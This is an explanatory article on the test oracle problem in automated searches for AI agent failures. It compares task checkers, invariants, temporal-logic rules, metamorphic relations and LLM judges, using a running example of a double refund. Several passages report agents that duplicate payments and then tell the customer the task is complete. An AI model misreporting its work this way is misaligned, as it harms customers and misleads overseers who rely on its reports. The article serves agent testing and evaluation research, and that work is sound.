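# The test oracle problem in automated searches for AI agent failures

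## What a failure search does and why it needs an oracle

The test oracle problem is the difficulty of deciding whether a system under test has behaved correctly. Software engineers have studied it since the late 1970s. It arises again with AI agents because developers now search for their failures automatically, and a search can produce thousands of runs that nobody has time to read. A program, called the *oracle*, must therefore identify which runs failed, and every oracle makes mistakes in doing so.

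An *agent* here is a language model that acts over several steps by calling tools, for example to look up an order, issue a refund or edit a file. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, treats the agent as a software system whose behaviour comes from both the model and the programs, settings and tool interfaces around it. The tools act on an *environment*, such as a shop's order database. A *run* is one execution of an agent on one task, and it leaves a record of actions, tool results and messages. A *configuration* is the environment settings that a search may change: the data in the database, what a tool returns, how long the tool takes to respond, and how a simulated customer behaves.

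### The search loop

A failure search repeats five steps until its budget runs out.

1. Propose a configuration, for example one in which the payment tool times out.
2. Run the agent on the task under that configuration and store the record.
3. Give the oracle the record, the final state of the environment, or both. It returns "pass" or "fail".
4. Keep the configuration and the run if the verdict is "fail", and discard them otherwise.
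5. Use the verdict to choose the next configuration, often one that resembles those that have already produced failures.

The search picks a configuration *c*, records the agent's run *z* under *c*, and adds (*c*, *z*) to a collection *F* if the oracle's verdict *O*(*c*, *z*) is "fail". It reports the size of *F* as the number of failures. This equals the number of real failures among the runs only if the oracle makes no errors, or wrongly fails as many runs as it wrongly passes.

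*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a current search of this kind. Each test, or "probe", consists of an environment, an instruction, a program that checks the outcome, and a *reference solution*, which is a sequence of actions known to complete the task. A search policy builds and runs probes within a fixed budget to find as many distinct kinds of failure as it can. When a run shows a new kind of failure, the policy schedules three sibling tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change the surroundings. If an agent analysed a CSV file and never saved its report, a sibling task might be to query a database and save the result as JSON. After three sibling attempts in a row, the policy goes back to exploring. The search collected 1,244 explained failures (one run can contain several) across 347 generated environments and 22 pairings of a model with its controlling software.

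Some tools leave out the fifth step. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, which tests agents in environments such as a grid world with lava tiles. AIProbe divides the range of each setting into equal intervals and samples from every interval, regardless of earlier verdicts. A wrong verdict there makes one entry in the results wrong, but in a search guided by its verdicts it also affects which configurations are tested next.

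### Where the oracle problem comes from

William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. Looking back thirty years later, Howden defined it as a way to tell whether a program's output or behaviour is correct. The correct answer can be hard to find. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker drew attention to "non-testable" programs, which people write to find an answer they don't already have. Weyuker suggested writing a second program, perhaps simpler and slower, and comparing their outputs. A tester can also often recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. For example, a cosine of 4.2 is wrong for any real angle.

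That observation leads to oracles that can judge only some cases. Howden gives the example of a program that merges two sorted files. If the length of the merged file differs from the combined length of the inputs, the program has certainly failed, but a file of the right length may still be wrong. If one input is empty and the output equals the other input, the program has certainly succeeded, but this test doesn't cover any other case.

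*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) sorts 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle's knowledge comes from. The largest group, 317 publications, concerns specified oracles, which check a system against a formal description of what it should do. Another 245 concern derived oracles, which take their standard from some other source, such as an earlier version of the program or its documentation. A further 76 concern implicit oracles, which detect behavior that is wrong in nearly any program, usually a crash. The remaining 56 cover cases where there is no automatic oracle and a person must judge, along with ways to reduce the work this takes.

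Automated oracles have always made some errors. *Test Oracle Automation in the Era of LLMs* (Molina, Gorla and d'Amorim, 2025) reports that one leading neural technique for writing test assertions produced up to 47% false alarms, and that techniques that infer rules from a program's runs produced up to 20%. Those figures are for conventional software, where the same input normally gives the same output.

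### Why agents make it harder

Automated search has succeeded most easily with implicit oracles. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program random inputs and waits for a crash. A crash is wrong on almost any input, so nobody has to specify the right output. Agent failures rarely produce such a clear signal, because an agent that has done the wrong thing usually finishes normally and writes a polite message.

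There is also usually no single right output to compare with. An agent may check the refund policy before or after it looks up the order, and it can word its reply in many ways. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, call correctness in agents "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same request can produce different and equally acceptable responses. They add that many failures are visible only in the sequence of steps, so an oracle that checks only the final answer will miss them. But an oracle that requires one particular sequence will reject agents that follow another good one.

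The same configuration also produces different runs, so a verdict applies to a single run, and one failed run does not establish that the configuration always causes failure. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much runs with an identical fault can differ, using simulated retail and airline tasks. In one fault, an airline tool reports that it has changed a booking when it has not. In one run, the agent reads the unchanged booking before telling the customer that the change has been made, and in another it reads the booking only afterwards. The agent makes the same false statement both times, but only in the first run had it already seen the contrary evidence. Across 1,191 runs with injected faults, there were 44 in which the agent relied on the false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point. The evidence came before the agent first used the affected fact in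 17 of them and after it in 27. An oracle that attributed all 44 to the agent ignoring evidence it had been shown would overstate how often that happened.

The problem most specific to a failure search is that changing the environment also changes the right answer. Barr and colleagues count database contents and platform settings as test inputs, alongside the explicit input. In an ordinary benchmark, someone writes down the expected outcome for one environment. A search then changes that environment, often with a program, and may not update the expected outcome. If the changed database shows that the shop has already refunded an order, the agent should decline to refund it again, but an oracle that still requires a refund will mark an agent that declines as failed.

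The change may also leave the agent with no correct action. Mehta and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that stops delivering packages because a new pallet blocks every path to the storage area. Retraining the robot would not fix that. They argue that people often attribute such failures "reflexively" to the agent. AIProbe therefore also gives each task to a separate planner. If the planner reaches the goal safely and the agent does not, the tool records an agent error. If the planner finds no safe plan, the tool attributes the failure to the environment. (The planner searches only to a limited depth, so its failure to find a plan is evidence, but not proof, that the task is impossible.) Huang and colleagues guard against the same problem before the run. They admit a probe only if the reference solution passes its checker and an agent that does nothing fails it. They also review the checker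 and the instructions, because some invalid tests pass the first two checks.

### A refund paid twice

Suppose, as a running example, that a customer asks a shop's agent to refund a $40 order, and the agent is instructed to refund it once. The agent has tools to look up an order, pay a refund, list the refunds already paid and write to the customer. Under ordinary settings it does this without trouble. The search then proposes a configuration in which the refund tool pays the $40 but returns a timeout instead of a confirmation. The agent takes the timeout to mean that nothing happened and calls the tool again. The second call works normally, so the customer has now received $80, and the agent writes that the refund is complete.

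The agent is at fault, because the list of refunds was available and would have shown the first payment. The retry was unjustified when the agent made it, regardless of the result. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) points out that after a timeout the first call may never have executed, may still be running, or may have finished without the agent seeing the result. It allows a retry only if the agent has proof that the first attempt ended without effect, or if the request carries an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeat and avoid acting on it twice. A retry that meets neither condition can still produce the right final state if the first call never executed. In one of the paper's conditions, 11 of the 41 simulated outcomes with the right final state came from unjustified retries. The refund example can use a simpler standard, under which the agent fails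 if it could have refunded the order exactly once and did not.

Agents do make this mistake, though how often depends on the fault. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 episodes with nine models on six simulated services and graded each against a ledger of what the services actually did. When a write took effect but its confirmation was lost, frontier models instructed to act exactly once duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, and weaker models in 18%. When the request was still in flight when it timed out, so checking showed nothing yet, the frontier models duplicated the write in 56% of episodes. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. The study's simulated refund tool ignores repeats, so the evidence comes from other writes, such as charges, emails and posts.

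If the configuration is changed so that the refund tool times out on every call and never pays, no sequence of actions can refund the order. The best an agent can do is stop and tell the customer that the refund has not gone through, which Li also lists as the correct response to a lasting outage. If the oracle still requires one refund in the database, every agent fails, even a flawless one. The same configuration is a fair test if the oracle accepts an honest report instead. Whether a test is valid therefore depends on the combination of configuration and oracle.

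A case between these two is harder to classify. Suppose the refund tool accepts no idempotency key and the first request is still in flight. Li compares two worlds, one where that request is lost and one where it executes after a delay *δ*. Let *λ* be the time a payment takes to appear in the list of refunds. An agent that always completes the task in the first world within some time *T* must at some point send a second request. The two worlds look identical until the original payment becomes visible, so if *δ* is greater than *T* + *λ*, the same agent also sends a second request in the other world and pays twice. An agent that never retries avoids the double payment but leaves the customer without a refund if the first request was lost. Without a known limit on the delay, no agent can guarantee the correct result in both worlds, however often it checks. Whoever writes the oracle has to decide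 whether a double refund here counts against the agent, and reasonable people could disagree.

### Names for the errors and the rates

The refund example is enough to define the errors.

| Configuration | What the agent does | Oracle's verdict | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool pays, then times out | Retries and refunds twice | Fail | Real failure, correctly marked |
| Tool pays, then times out | Retries and refunds twice | Pass | Missed failure |
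| Tool pays, then times out | Checks the list, finds the payment, stops | Fail | False failure |
| Tool never pays, oracle requires a refund | Reports honestly that the refund did not go through | Fail | Failure on an invalid test |

A *missed failure* is a run that the oracle passes although the agent failed. One could arise if the oracle were a language model that judged the run by the agent's cheerful closing message. A *false failure* is a run that the oracle marks as failed although the agent did what it was asked. A program that required a refund call to return "success" would produce one here, since the careful agent's only refund call returned a timeout. Barr and colleagues call an oracle "sound" if it accepts only acceptable behaviour, and so has no missed failures, and "complete" if it accepts all acceptable behaviour, and so has no false failures. They note that an oracle cannot,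 in general, be both.

An *invalid test* is a task that nobody can do as stated, or one whose oracle requires something the agent was never told about. The refund tool that never pays is an example of the first kind. An example of the second would be an oracle that required an internal reason code on the refund when neither the instructions nor the tools mentioned one. A *spurious failure* is any reported failure that is not the agent's fault, either a false failure or a failure on an invalid test.

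Three rates describe how well an oracle does. Suppose a search makes 100 runs on valid tests, and the agent really fails in 20 of them. The oracle marks 18 of those 20 as failures, along with 8 of the 80 sound runs. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the oracle marks, 18 out of 20, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of sound runs that it passes, 72 out of 80, also 90%. *Precision* is the share of marked failures that are real, 18 out of 26, or about 69%. If the search also makes four runs with the refund tool that never pays, and the oracle marks all four as failures, precision falls to 18 out of 30, or 60%. Sensitivity and specificity don't change, because they cover only valid tests. An oracle with 90% sensitivity and specificity can therefore still produce a list of failures in which two out of five are spurious.

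"Positive" here means "marked as a failure", so a false positive is a false failure and a false negative is a missed failure. Molina and colleagues use the words this way, as does most writing on software testing. Many papers on grading agents treat success as positive instead; the checker that Huang and colleagues define, for instance, returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. In such papers, the false positive rate is the share of real failures that the oracle marked as successes, which is one minus the sensitivity.

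## Five ways to decide that an agent failed

An oracle can catch only the failures that show up in the evidence it examines. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) gives an example from a simulated airline. A customer asks to cancel a reservation, and the airline's policy requires the agent to refuse. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. A program that compares the final database with the expected one fails the run, because the reservation should still be there. A language model that reads the conversation passes the run. A much simpler program, which checks only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one occurred, also fails the run.

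People who test agents can use five kinds of oracle. A *task checker* compares the outcome of a run with what the task required. A *state invariant* is a condition on the environment that must hold during every task. A *property specification* is a formal rule about the order or content of the agent's actions. A fourth kind of oracle compares several runs with one another. The fifth is a language model, the *judge*, which reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent failed.

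### Task checkers

A common task checker uses what *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls final-state evaluation. It works in four steps.

1. Load the task's starting database into a fresh environment and execute the reference solution there.
2. Save the resulting database as the target.
3. When the agent's run ends, compare its database with the target.
4. Search the agent's messages for any information that the task required it to give.

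*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a checker of this kind for a simulated shop and a simulated airline. The checker scores the database and the agent's messages as 1 or 0 each and multiplies the two scores, so a run passes only if both are right. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle. The return must be the only change to the database, and the agent's messages must contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64", two amounts the customer asked about. The agent can look up records in any order and word its replies freely. The checker works only if the task has a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues wrote each simulated customer's instructions to allow just one. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those the agent rarely or never passed, since a low success rate can be a sign of ambiguous instructions.

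In the refund example, the target database contains one $40 refund. The agent that retries after the timeout leaves two refunds, so the checker correctly fails it. The agent that looks at the list of refunds and stops leaves one, so it passes.

The verdict can be wrong when a search changes the environment but keeps the old target, as with the refund tool that never pays. Replaying the reference solution under the changed settings fixes that case, because its refund call also fails and the new target contains no refund. But replaying can introduce another error. Suppose the tool rejects the first call with a message that it has done nothing, and accepts the second. A reference solution with a single refund call produces a target with no refund, so the checker marks a good agent as failed when it reads the message, tries again and pays the customer. To avoid this, the reference solution would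 have to react to what the tools return, as the agent does, and it would no longer be a fixed sequence of actions.

Checkers also differ in how much of the database they compare. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on 507 business tasks, compares the whole final database and lists the fields that differ. This catches duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects, but it can also fail a run over a harmless difference, such as a helpful note the agent added to the order. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) use narrower conditions for their telecom tasks, such as whether the customer's phone service is connected. They test these conditions by applying the reference solution and confirming that the task counts as solved only once every step is complete. Narrow conditions allow harmless differences but miss some harmful ones. For example, "the order has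 a refund" is still true after a double refund. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, falls between these approaches by listing one or more acceptable end states for each required outcome.

An agent can also make a mistake and repair it. *StateForge* (2026) judges a run by the difference between its starting and final states, and an error need not count against the agent if the agent undoes the effects. Under such a rule, an agent that issued a refund twice and then reversed the second payment could pass, and whoever writes the checker has to decide whether it should.

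A cruder test is to check whether the agent's reply contains a required string. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run in which a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the others would cost. The agent correctly answered $708. The checker failed the run, even though the database was right, because it required the string "1628", a total that included the cancelled reservations. This kind of test can just as easily pass a run that failed, since "I could not refund your $40" contains "40".

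For agents that write code, the task checker is often a set of unit tests. Each test pairs an input with an expected output, and whoever writes the test has to work out the correct output. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, write tests for seven sets of programming problems, then examined the faulty tests. For one set, 89% of the faulty tests had a wrong expected output and 11% had an invalid input. The other sets showed a similar pattern.

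A search that generates its own tasks has the same difficulty, because it must generate the checkers too. In *Veritas* (2026), a language model writes a Python function that receives the messages and the database before and after a run, and returns "true" only if the agent completed the task. The model has to infer from the task description which changes should happen and when the agent should refuse. It is instructed not to invent field names, but also to make the function return "false" when a field is missing. So if the function looks for a field that doesn't exist, it reports that the agent failed, even if the agent completed the task.

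Even a correct checker misses failures that don't affect the outcome it checks. For example, the shop's policy requires an agent to ask the customer to confirm a return, but Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could skip this step and still pass. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested shop, airline and telecom agents against business rules, and about 60% of the runs that broke a rule had nothing wrong in the final state.

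### State invariants

An invariant is a condition that must hold throughout a run, so an oracle can check it without a target outcome. For example, a shop's total refunds on any order must never exceed the customer's total payments for it. The oracle recomputes both totals after each tool call and fails the run if refunds exceed payments.

The double refund violates the condition at the second payment, when *R* reaches $80 and *P* is still $40. The condition requires no reference solution and works for every task in the shop, however slowly the tools respond. When the refund tool never pays, *R* stays at zero, so an agent that honestly reports the problem passes.

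An agent that lies about the refund also passes, as does one that does nothing. An invariant specifies only what must never happen, not what the customer wanted, so its typical error is to miss a failure. Like Howden's check on the length of a merged file, it can prove a failure but not a success. It can even miss the double refund. If the customer had paid $100 for several items and was returning one worth $40, two refunds would total $80, which is less than the payment. A stricter invariant, allowing at most one refund per returned item, would catch this.

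Quan and colleagues have a language model infer such conditions from the tools an agent can use. For example, it looks for calls that are each acceptable but together exceed a limit, such as calls that issue several compensation certificates for the same incident.

An invariant produces false failures when it omits a legitimate exception, such as a goodwill payment on top of a full refund. The search can also cause them. If it edits the database, it may create an order whose refunds already exceed its payments, so the invariant fails before the agent acts. The oracle should therefore test the invariant on the starting state and, if it breaks later, identify the call that broke it. These checks matter especially for invariants on the tools themselves. *HERA* (2026) checks that reading data never changes it and that a failed call leaves no partial update. A search that makes the refund tool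 pay and then time out arguably violates the invariant on failed calls by design. If the oracle counted this violation against the agent, it would fail every run under that configuration, including the careful agent's.

### Property specifications

Many rules concern the order of events, which a condition on the state cannot express. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that temporal logic has become the dominant language for specifying such rules for agents. Temporal logic adds time operators to ordinary logic: G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "next" and U for "until". One of the survey's examples, G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access), forbids access to data whenever the agent has not authenticated itself.

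An error in translating a rule into logic can produce false failures. The rule "no write before the customer confirms" needs the "weak until" operator, W. The formula (¬write) W confirm accepts a run in which the customer never confirms and the agent never writes. The more obvious formula, (¬write) U confirm, uses the standard "until", which also requires the customer to confirm eventually. A run in which the customer declines and the agent rightly changes nothing would violate this formula and be wrongly counted as a failure.

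For the refund example, a suitable rule might be that after a refund call for an order times out, the agent must not call the refund tool for that order again until it has listed the refunds. With *o* standing for the order, this becomes:

G(timeout(*o*) → X(¬refund(*o*) W list(*o*)))

The rule catches an immediate retry even when the final state is correct. But it misses an agent that lists the refunds, sees the first payment and pays again anyway, because it requires only that the agent check, whatever the result. It also wrongly flags an agent that retries at once with an idempotency key, which is safe. To fix both problems, the rule has to refer to what the calls contained and returned.

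Current specification languages for agents therefore combine temporal operators with data. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each step's tool name, arguments, result and position in the run. A rule can range over values that appear in the run, so a rule about "every refunded order" expands into one check per order. A rule can also require every identifier in the agent's final answer to appear in some tool result, which would catch an agent that invented a refund number. *MENTOR* (2026) groups its rules by the thing they concern, such as a single order. The rule writer must specify how to match calls to orders, since otherwise checking one order's refunds could allow a retry on another. Agent-C, the language in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), lets rules refer to the current state of the tools as well as to earlier results. It assumes that no other process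 changes that state, which would be false if a delayed refund executed in the background.

Testers can also write such rules as assertions in ordinary code. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) record each of an agent's operations in a trace and run assertions on it with standard testing software. They replace the language model with prepared replies to make the tests repeatable. This works well for testing the program around the model, but a search for the model's own mistakes has to run the real model.

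Some rules can be judged only once the run is over. Elkoussy and Perez explain that a rule requiring something to happen eventually, such as "The agent eventually tells the customer the result", cannot be violated while the agent might still do it. If the search stops a slow run at its step limit, the oracle reports a violation, even though the agent may have been about to comply.

It can also be hard to tell whether an event happened. A refund call appears in the record as a definite event, but whether the customer confirmed depends on what the customer wrote. Quan and colleagues leave such conditions to a judge. *BABA-Bench* leaves them out of its grade. Its 47 simulated worlds contain 76 rules about prohibited actions that a program can check, and another 134 rules of conduct that would need a judgement about the transcript.

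Finally, someone has to identify the rules that the agent should follow. Quan and colleagues extract them from the agent's instructions, its tool definitions and a language model's general knowledge of the business. They rewrite each rule as Given (the circumstances), When (the request) and Then (what the agent must, may or must not do). One airline rule allows cancellation if any of four conditions holds, such as the customer having booked within the last 24 hours. A test of whether the agent wrongly cancels must therefore make all four conditions false. If only one is false, the agent may still be allowed to cancel, and an oracle that required a refusal would report a false failure. Reviewers judged 88% of the 551 resulting rules correct, but only 81% of those that came from the model's general knowledge. A wrong rule can cause the same false failure in every run it applies to.

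### Margins instead of verdicts

The oracles described so far return "pass" or "fail". Engineers who test physical control systems often compute a number instead. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes their method, *falsification*. The engineer supplies a simulator and a specification in signal temporal logic, which describes quantities that vary over time. A search then looks for a starting state and inputs that make the system violate the specification. The search uses the *robustness value*, or margin, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates the specification.

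For the rule "spending stays below 100", let *x*(*t*) be the total spent by time *t*. The margin is

ρ = min over *t* of (100 − *x*(*t*)).

Suppose that under configuration A the total goes from 20 to 55 to 80. The differences from 100 are 80, 45 and 20, so the margin, the smallest of these, is 20. Under configuration B the total goes from 20 to 60 to 97, which gives a margin of 3. A pass-or-fail oracle would pass both runs, leaving the search no basis for choosing between them. The margins show that B came closer to failure, so the search can try variations of B. If one of them takes the total to 115, the margin is −15, and the search has found a failure.

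*Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) explains how to build margins for longer formulas. The condition *v* ≤ ε has the margin ε − *v*. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over time, as in *NL2SpaTiaL* (2025), and "eventually" takes the maximum. A tester who uses "and" to join a rule about dollars to a rule about seconds has to put them on a common scale. Otherwise, because "and" keeps only the smaller margin, the search may follow whichever rule has the smaller values.

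Margins suit agents less well, because an agent's failure is often a single discrete act. Suppose refunds on the order must never total more than $40, and every refund is for the full amount. The margin is then 40 with no refund, 0 with one and −40 with two, with no values in between. A search that minimised this margin would favour runs with one refund over runs with none, but the margin doesn't measure how close the agent came to refunding twice. The correct run, with one refund, also has a margin of exactly zero, so the sign doesn't determine whether it passed. A tester could instead measure something continuous, such as how long the agent waits after a timeout before trying again. The search could then look for shorter waits, but a short wait is not in itself a failure.

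Elkoussy and Perez offer a different graded score. Each rule has a weight, and the score is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. Suppose "look up the order" and "list the refunds after a timeout" each have weight 1, and "refund once" has weight 3. The agent that retries blindly breaks the last two rules, so it scores 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The score measures how many rules the agent broke, weighted by importance, not how close it came to breaking one. The tester chooses the weights, and if they are badly chosen, a run that breaks several trivial rules can score lower than one that pays a customer twice.

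### Relations between runs

Even if nobody knows the right outcome, an oracle can check whether two outcomes are consistent with each other. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed this approach, called *metamorphic testing*, in 1998. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) illustrates it with squaring, where negating the input must leave the output unchanged. One such relation can serve as the oracle for any number of tests. In the formal version in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), a relation between inputs implies a relation between outputs, and the oracle reports a fault when the inputs satisfy their relation but the outputs do not.

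*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) applies this to agents by comparing final states instead of texts. An agent should reach an equivalent state if the request uses synonyms, lists its constraints in a different order, writes a date in another format or includes irrelevant details. Gupta still uses a task checker to examine each final state, so the relation adds tests but doesn't replace the checker. A search without a checker could directly compare the databases left by the two runs.

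In the refund example, the search could word the request in two ways while the refund tool pays and then times out in both runs. If the agent refunds once in one run and twice in the other, at least one of the runs is wrong, though the relation does not show which. If the agent refunds twice in both runs, the outcomes match and the oracle misses the failure. A relation can also cover changes in the environment, such as that a slow response from a tool should not change how much the customer receives, provided the agent can find out what happened. If the tool never pays, that relation no longer applies, and an oracle that still used it would report a failure on an invalid test.

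Chance also produces violations. If an agent's runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, two runs of the same request disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Gupta reports a success rate of 96.9% on the original requests and 88.1% on moderately altered ones. If every task had these rates, an original and an altered run would disagree about 14% of the time, but two runs of the original request would disagree about 6% of the time. A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the wording mattered, and the tester needs to run each version several times and compare the success rates.

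Comparing two runs also assumes that they started from the same state. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) studies this by replaying recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps, where randomness and hidden state can make a replay diverge. It accepts a replay only if the printed output matches apart from line endings and surrounding whitespace, 12 database files match byte for byte, and the task checker returns the same result. If a final state is missing, it records "unknown" instead of counting a difference.

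*Differential testing* gives the same task to another system, such as a second agent or a planner like the one in AIProbe, and compares the results. It works well for the refund that nobody can pay, because neither agent can produce a refund, so their databases agree and the oracle reports no failure. But two good agents may reach different acceptable outcomes, and the oracle then reports a false failure.

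The method is weakest when both systems make the same mistake, as two agents might if they both tend to retry after a timeout. *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) gives an example of errors that cancel out in an operating system and compiler that a coding agent wrote. One test program used the same wrong formula to write to arrays and to read from them, so it got back what it had put in and passed. The defect appeared only when a program read an array that the Linux kernel had written.

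Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, compute the right answers exactly instead of relying on a reference that could be wrong. A program analyses every reachable state in a formal model of a small environment, such as a slippery grid. They then compare a language model's statements about the environment with the program's results. To do the same for a shop, someone would first have to write a formal model of its order system.

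Monperrus also used an oracle that needs neither an expected answer nor a reference. The coding agent's compiler compiled its own source code, and the resulting compiler then compiled the same source again. The two sets of binaries had to be identical. A rough counterpart for agents is to check that the refund ledger doesn't change when the customer repeats a refund request that the agent has already completed.

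### Judges

A judge needs no reference solution, and it can assess things that are hard to put into a formula, such as whether the customer understood what they were agreeing to. It is also cheap if the model is small. Im spent $5.10 to have a judge with access to the policy document assess all 2,160 runs. The evidence a judge receives determines which failures it can detect.

In the refund example, a judge that read only the agent's final message would have no reason to fail the run. The tool calls show a timeout followed by a retry, which is suspicious but doesn't prove that the customer received two payments. The refund ledger shows both payments, for a total of $80. But giving the judge more evidence can be unfair to the agent. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the judge to assess the agent only on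 what the agent could see, namely its instructions and the tool results. Without such a restriction, a judge with access to the ledger might blame an agent for a delayed payment that no check could have revealed at the time.

Missing evidence can make a sound run look bad. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports two examples from a study of banking agents. The judges' first prompt left out an identity check that the bank's software had already run, so a truthful statement about that check could look made up. A person who labelled 100 runs from a sheet with the same omission later had to correct nine labels. The judges also often marked as misleading a phrase that the bank's manual requires agents to use.

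Testers may have to shorten long records, which could remove the one line that proves a failure. Im's judge received every message and tool call, but at most 600 characters of each tool result. If a transcript exceeded 12,000 characters, the judge received only its beginning and end. Im found that restoring the full text changed the results little.

The judge's instructions usually contain a *rubric*, which lists what to assess. The rubric in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* has several dimensions scored from 1 to 5, such as whether the agent followed the prescribed steps in order. A separate yes-or-no item records whether the agent claimed to have done something without a successful tool call. That item would not catch the double refund, because the second refund call succeeded.

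*CXBench* (2026) uses a checklist instead. For each item, the judge returns a verdict, a severity, a pointer to an event in the record and the evidence. A run fails the judge's part of the test if it fails any item, however minor. A longer checklist therefore makes a false failure more likely. If a judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing each of ten items, it will fail a sound run about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

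Kohl and colleagues note that a score becomes a verdict only when someone sets a threshold. On a scale from 1 to 5, failing every run below 4 catches more real failures than failing every run below 2, but it also fails more sound runs. A search can minimise the score, but the step from 4 to 3 has no fixed meaning, unlike a margin in dollars, and the search may be following small changes in tone.

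Judges can also invent evidence, and a program can catch some of it. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) requires a judge to quote the passage when it reports that an agent's files contain a certain rule. Code then searches the files for the quotation and rejects the finding if it isn't there. Quan and colleagues check quotations from the record of a run in a similar way and leave the question undecided if the check fails. These checks establish that the text exists, but the judge may still have misread it.

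Several verdicts are better than one only if their errors differ. If three judges each err independently on 10% of runs, the majority is wrong only when at least two err, or on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of runs. Repeated calls to the same model are far from independent. Im called the judge twice per run and treated a tie as a pass. The two calls agreed on 98.2% of runs, so the second call added little, and any mistake caused by the model's general biases would usually appear in both. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) takes the majority of three calls to one model and estimates that its results still vary by two to three percentage points.

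Panels of different models offer more independence. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) compares four judges with their combined score and finds that the judges rank the tested agents in broadly similar order (Kendall's W = 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is reassuring for ranking agents, because errors on individual runs can average out. But a failure search depends on the verdict for each run, and judges can agree on which agent is better while disagreeing about many of the runs.

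In general, a judge tends to miss failures when the agent sounds successful. Im's judge, measured against human labels, erred mostly in that direction.

### Combining oracles

Since each oracle misses something, many test tools use more than one, and often fail a run if any of them fails it. Yao and colleagues do this with their checks of the database and the required strings. *BABA-Bench* passes a run only if the agent reached the required outcomes, had permission for each protected step, relied only on facts it had confirmed and did nothing prohibited. *CoArena* (2026) describes a flight booking grader that requires a nonstop itinerary in the final state and no payment step in the record. It publishes such a grader only after a reference run passes and the run that exposed the problem fails again.

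This strictness makes sense for a benchmark because it makes a pass hard to earn, but in a failure search, each added component adds its own false failures to the list. Suppose two oracles each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and err independently. If either can fail a run, together they catch 99% of real failures but pass only 81% of sound runs. If both must fail it, they catch 81% of real failures and pass 99% of sound runs. Researchers who want a trustworthy list may prefer to require both and accept missing more real failures.

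Other tools divide the work by the kind of evidence. Quan and colleagues use code to check arguments, states and the order of events, and use the judge only for conditions about the conversation. *Context2Agent Bench* computes the score with programs alone and uses its judge only to explain the result. ToolSandbox, as *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) summarises it, checks for milestones during and at the end of a run and for events that must not occur, so it combines a task checker with simple property specifications.

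A combination also needs a rule for missing verdicts. *RecreationWorld* (2026), which tests agents on rebuilding applications, counts a test case as failed if it crashes or never runs. Monperrus also recommends treating a missing verdict as a failure, because a coding agent that trusts a false "pass" will leave the defect in place. In a search for agent failures, however, this rule would count every checker crash as an agent failure. It is better for such a search to give those runs a third verdict, "undecided", and record them separately.

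The table compares the oracles from the point of view of a failure search.

| Oracle | What it needs | Cost | Graded signal | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task checker | A reference solution or expected outcome for each task and configuration | High to write, low to run | Usually none; for code, the share of tests passed | False failure if another outcome is acceptable or the configuration has changed the right one; misses faults in how the agent got there |
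| State invariant | A general condition and access to the state | Low | A margin, if the condition is numerical | Missed failure |
| Property specification | Formal rules and a full record of events | Moderate to write, low to run | A margin or a weighted score | False failure if the rule lacks an exception; missed failure if no rule applies |
| Metamorphic relation | A change that should not affect the outcome | At least two runs per test, and more to allow for chance | Weak: the difference in success rates | False failure by chance; misses mistakes common to both runs |
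| Differential comparison | A second agent, a planner or a formal model | One reference result per configuration | Weak: the size of the difference | Misses shared mistakes; false failure if both outcomes are acceptable |
| Judge | A record, a rubric and a threshold | One or more model calls per run | A score without a fixed unit | Missed failure if the agent sounds successful; false failure if evidence is missing |

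## How oracle errors change a failure count

An oracle that judges most runs correctly can still give a badly wrong failure count when failures are rare. The error is easiest to calculate when a tester collects a fixed batch of runs without looking at the verdicts, such as one run under each of 10,000 randomly chosen configurations. A guided search doesn't meet this condition because it uses the verdicts to choose its runs.

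### From real failures to reported failures

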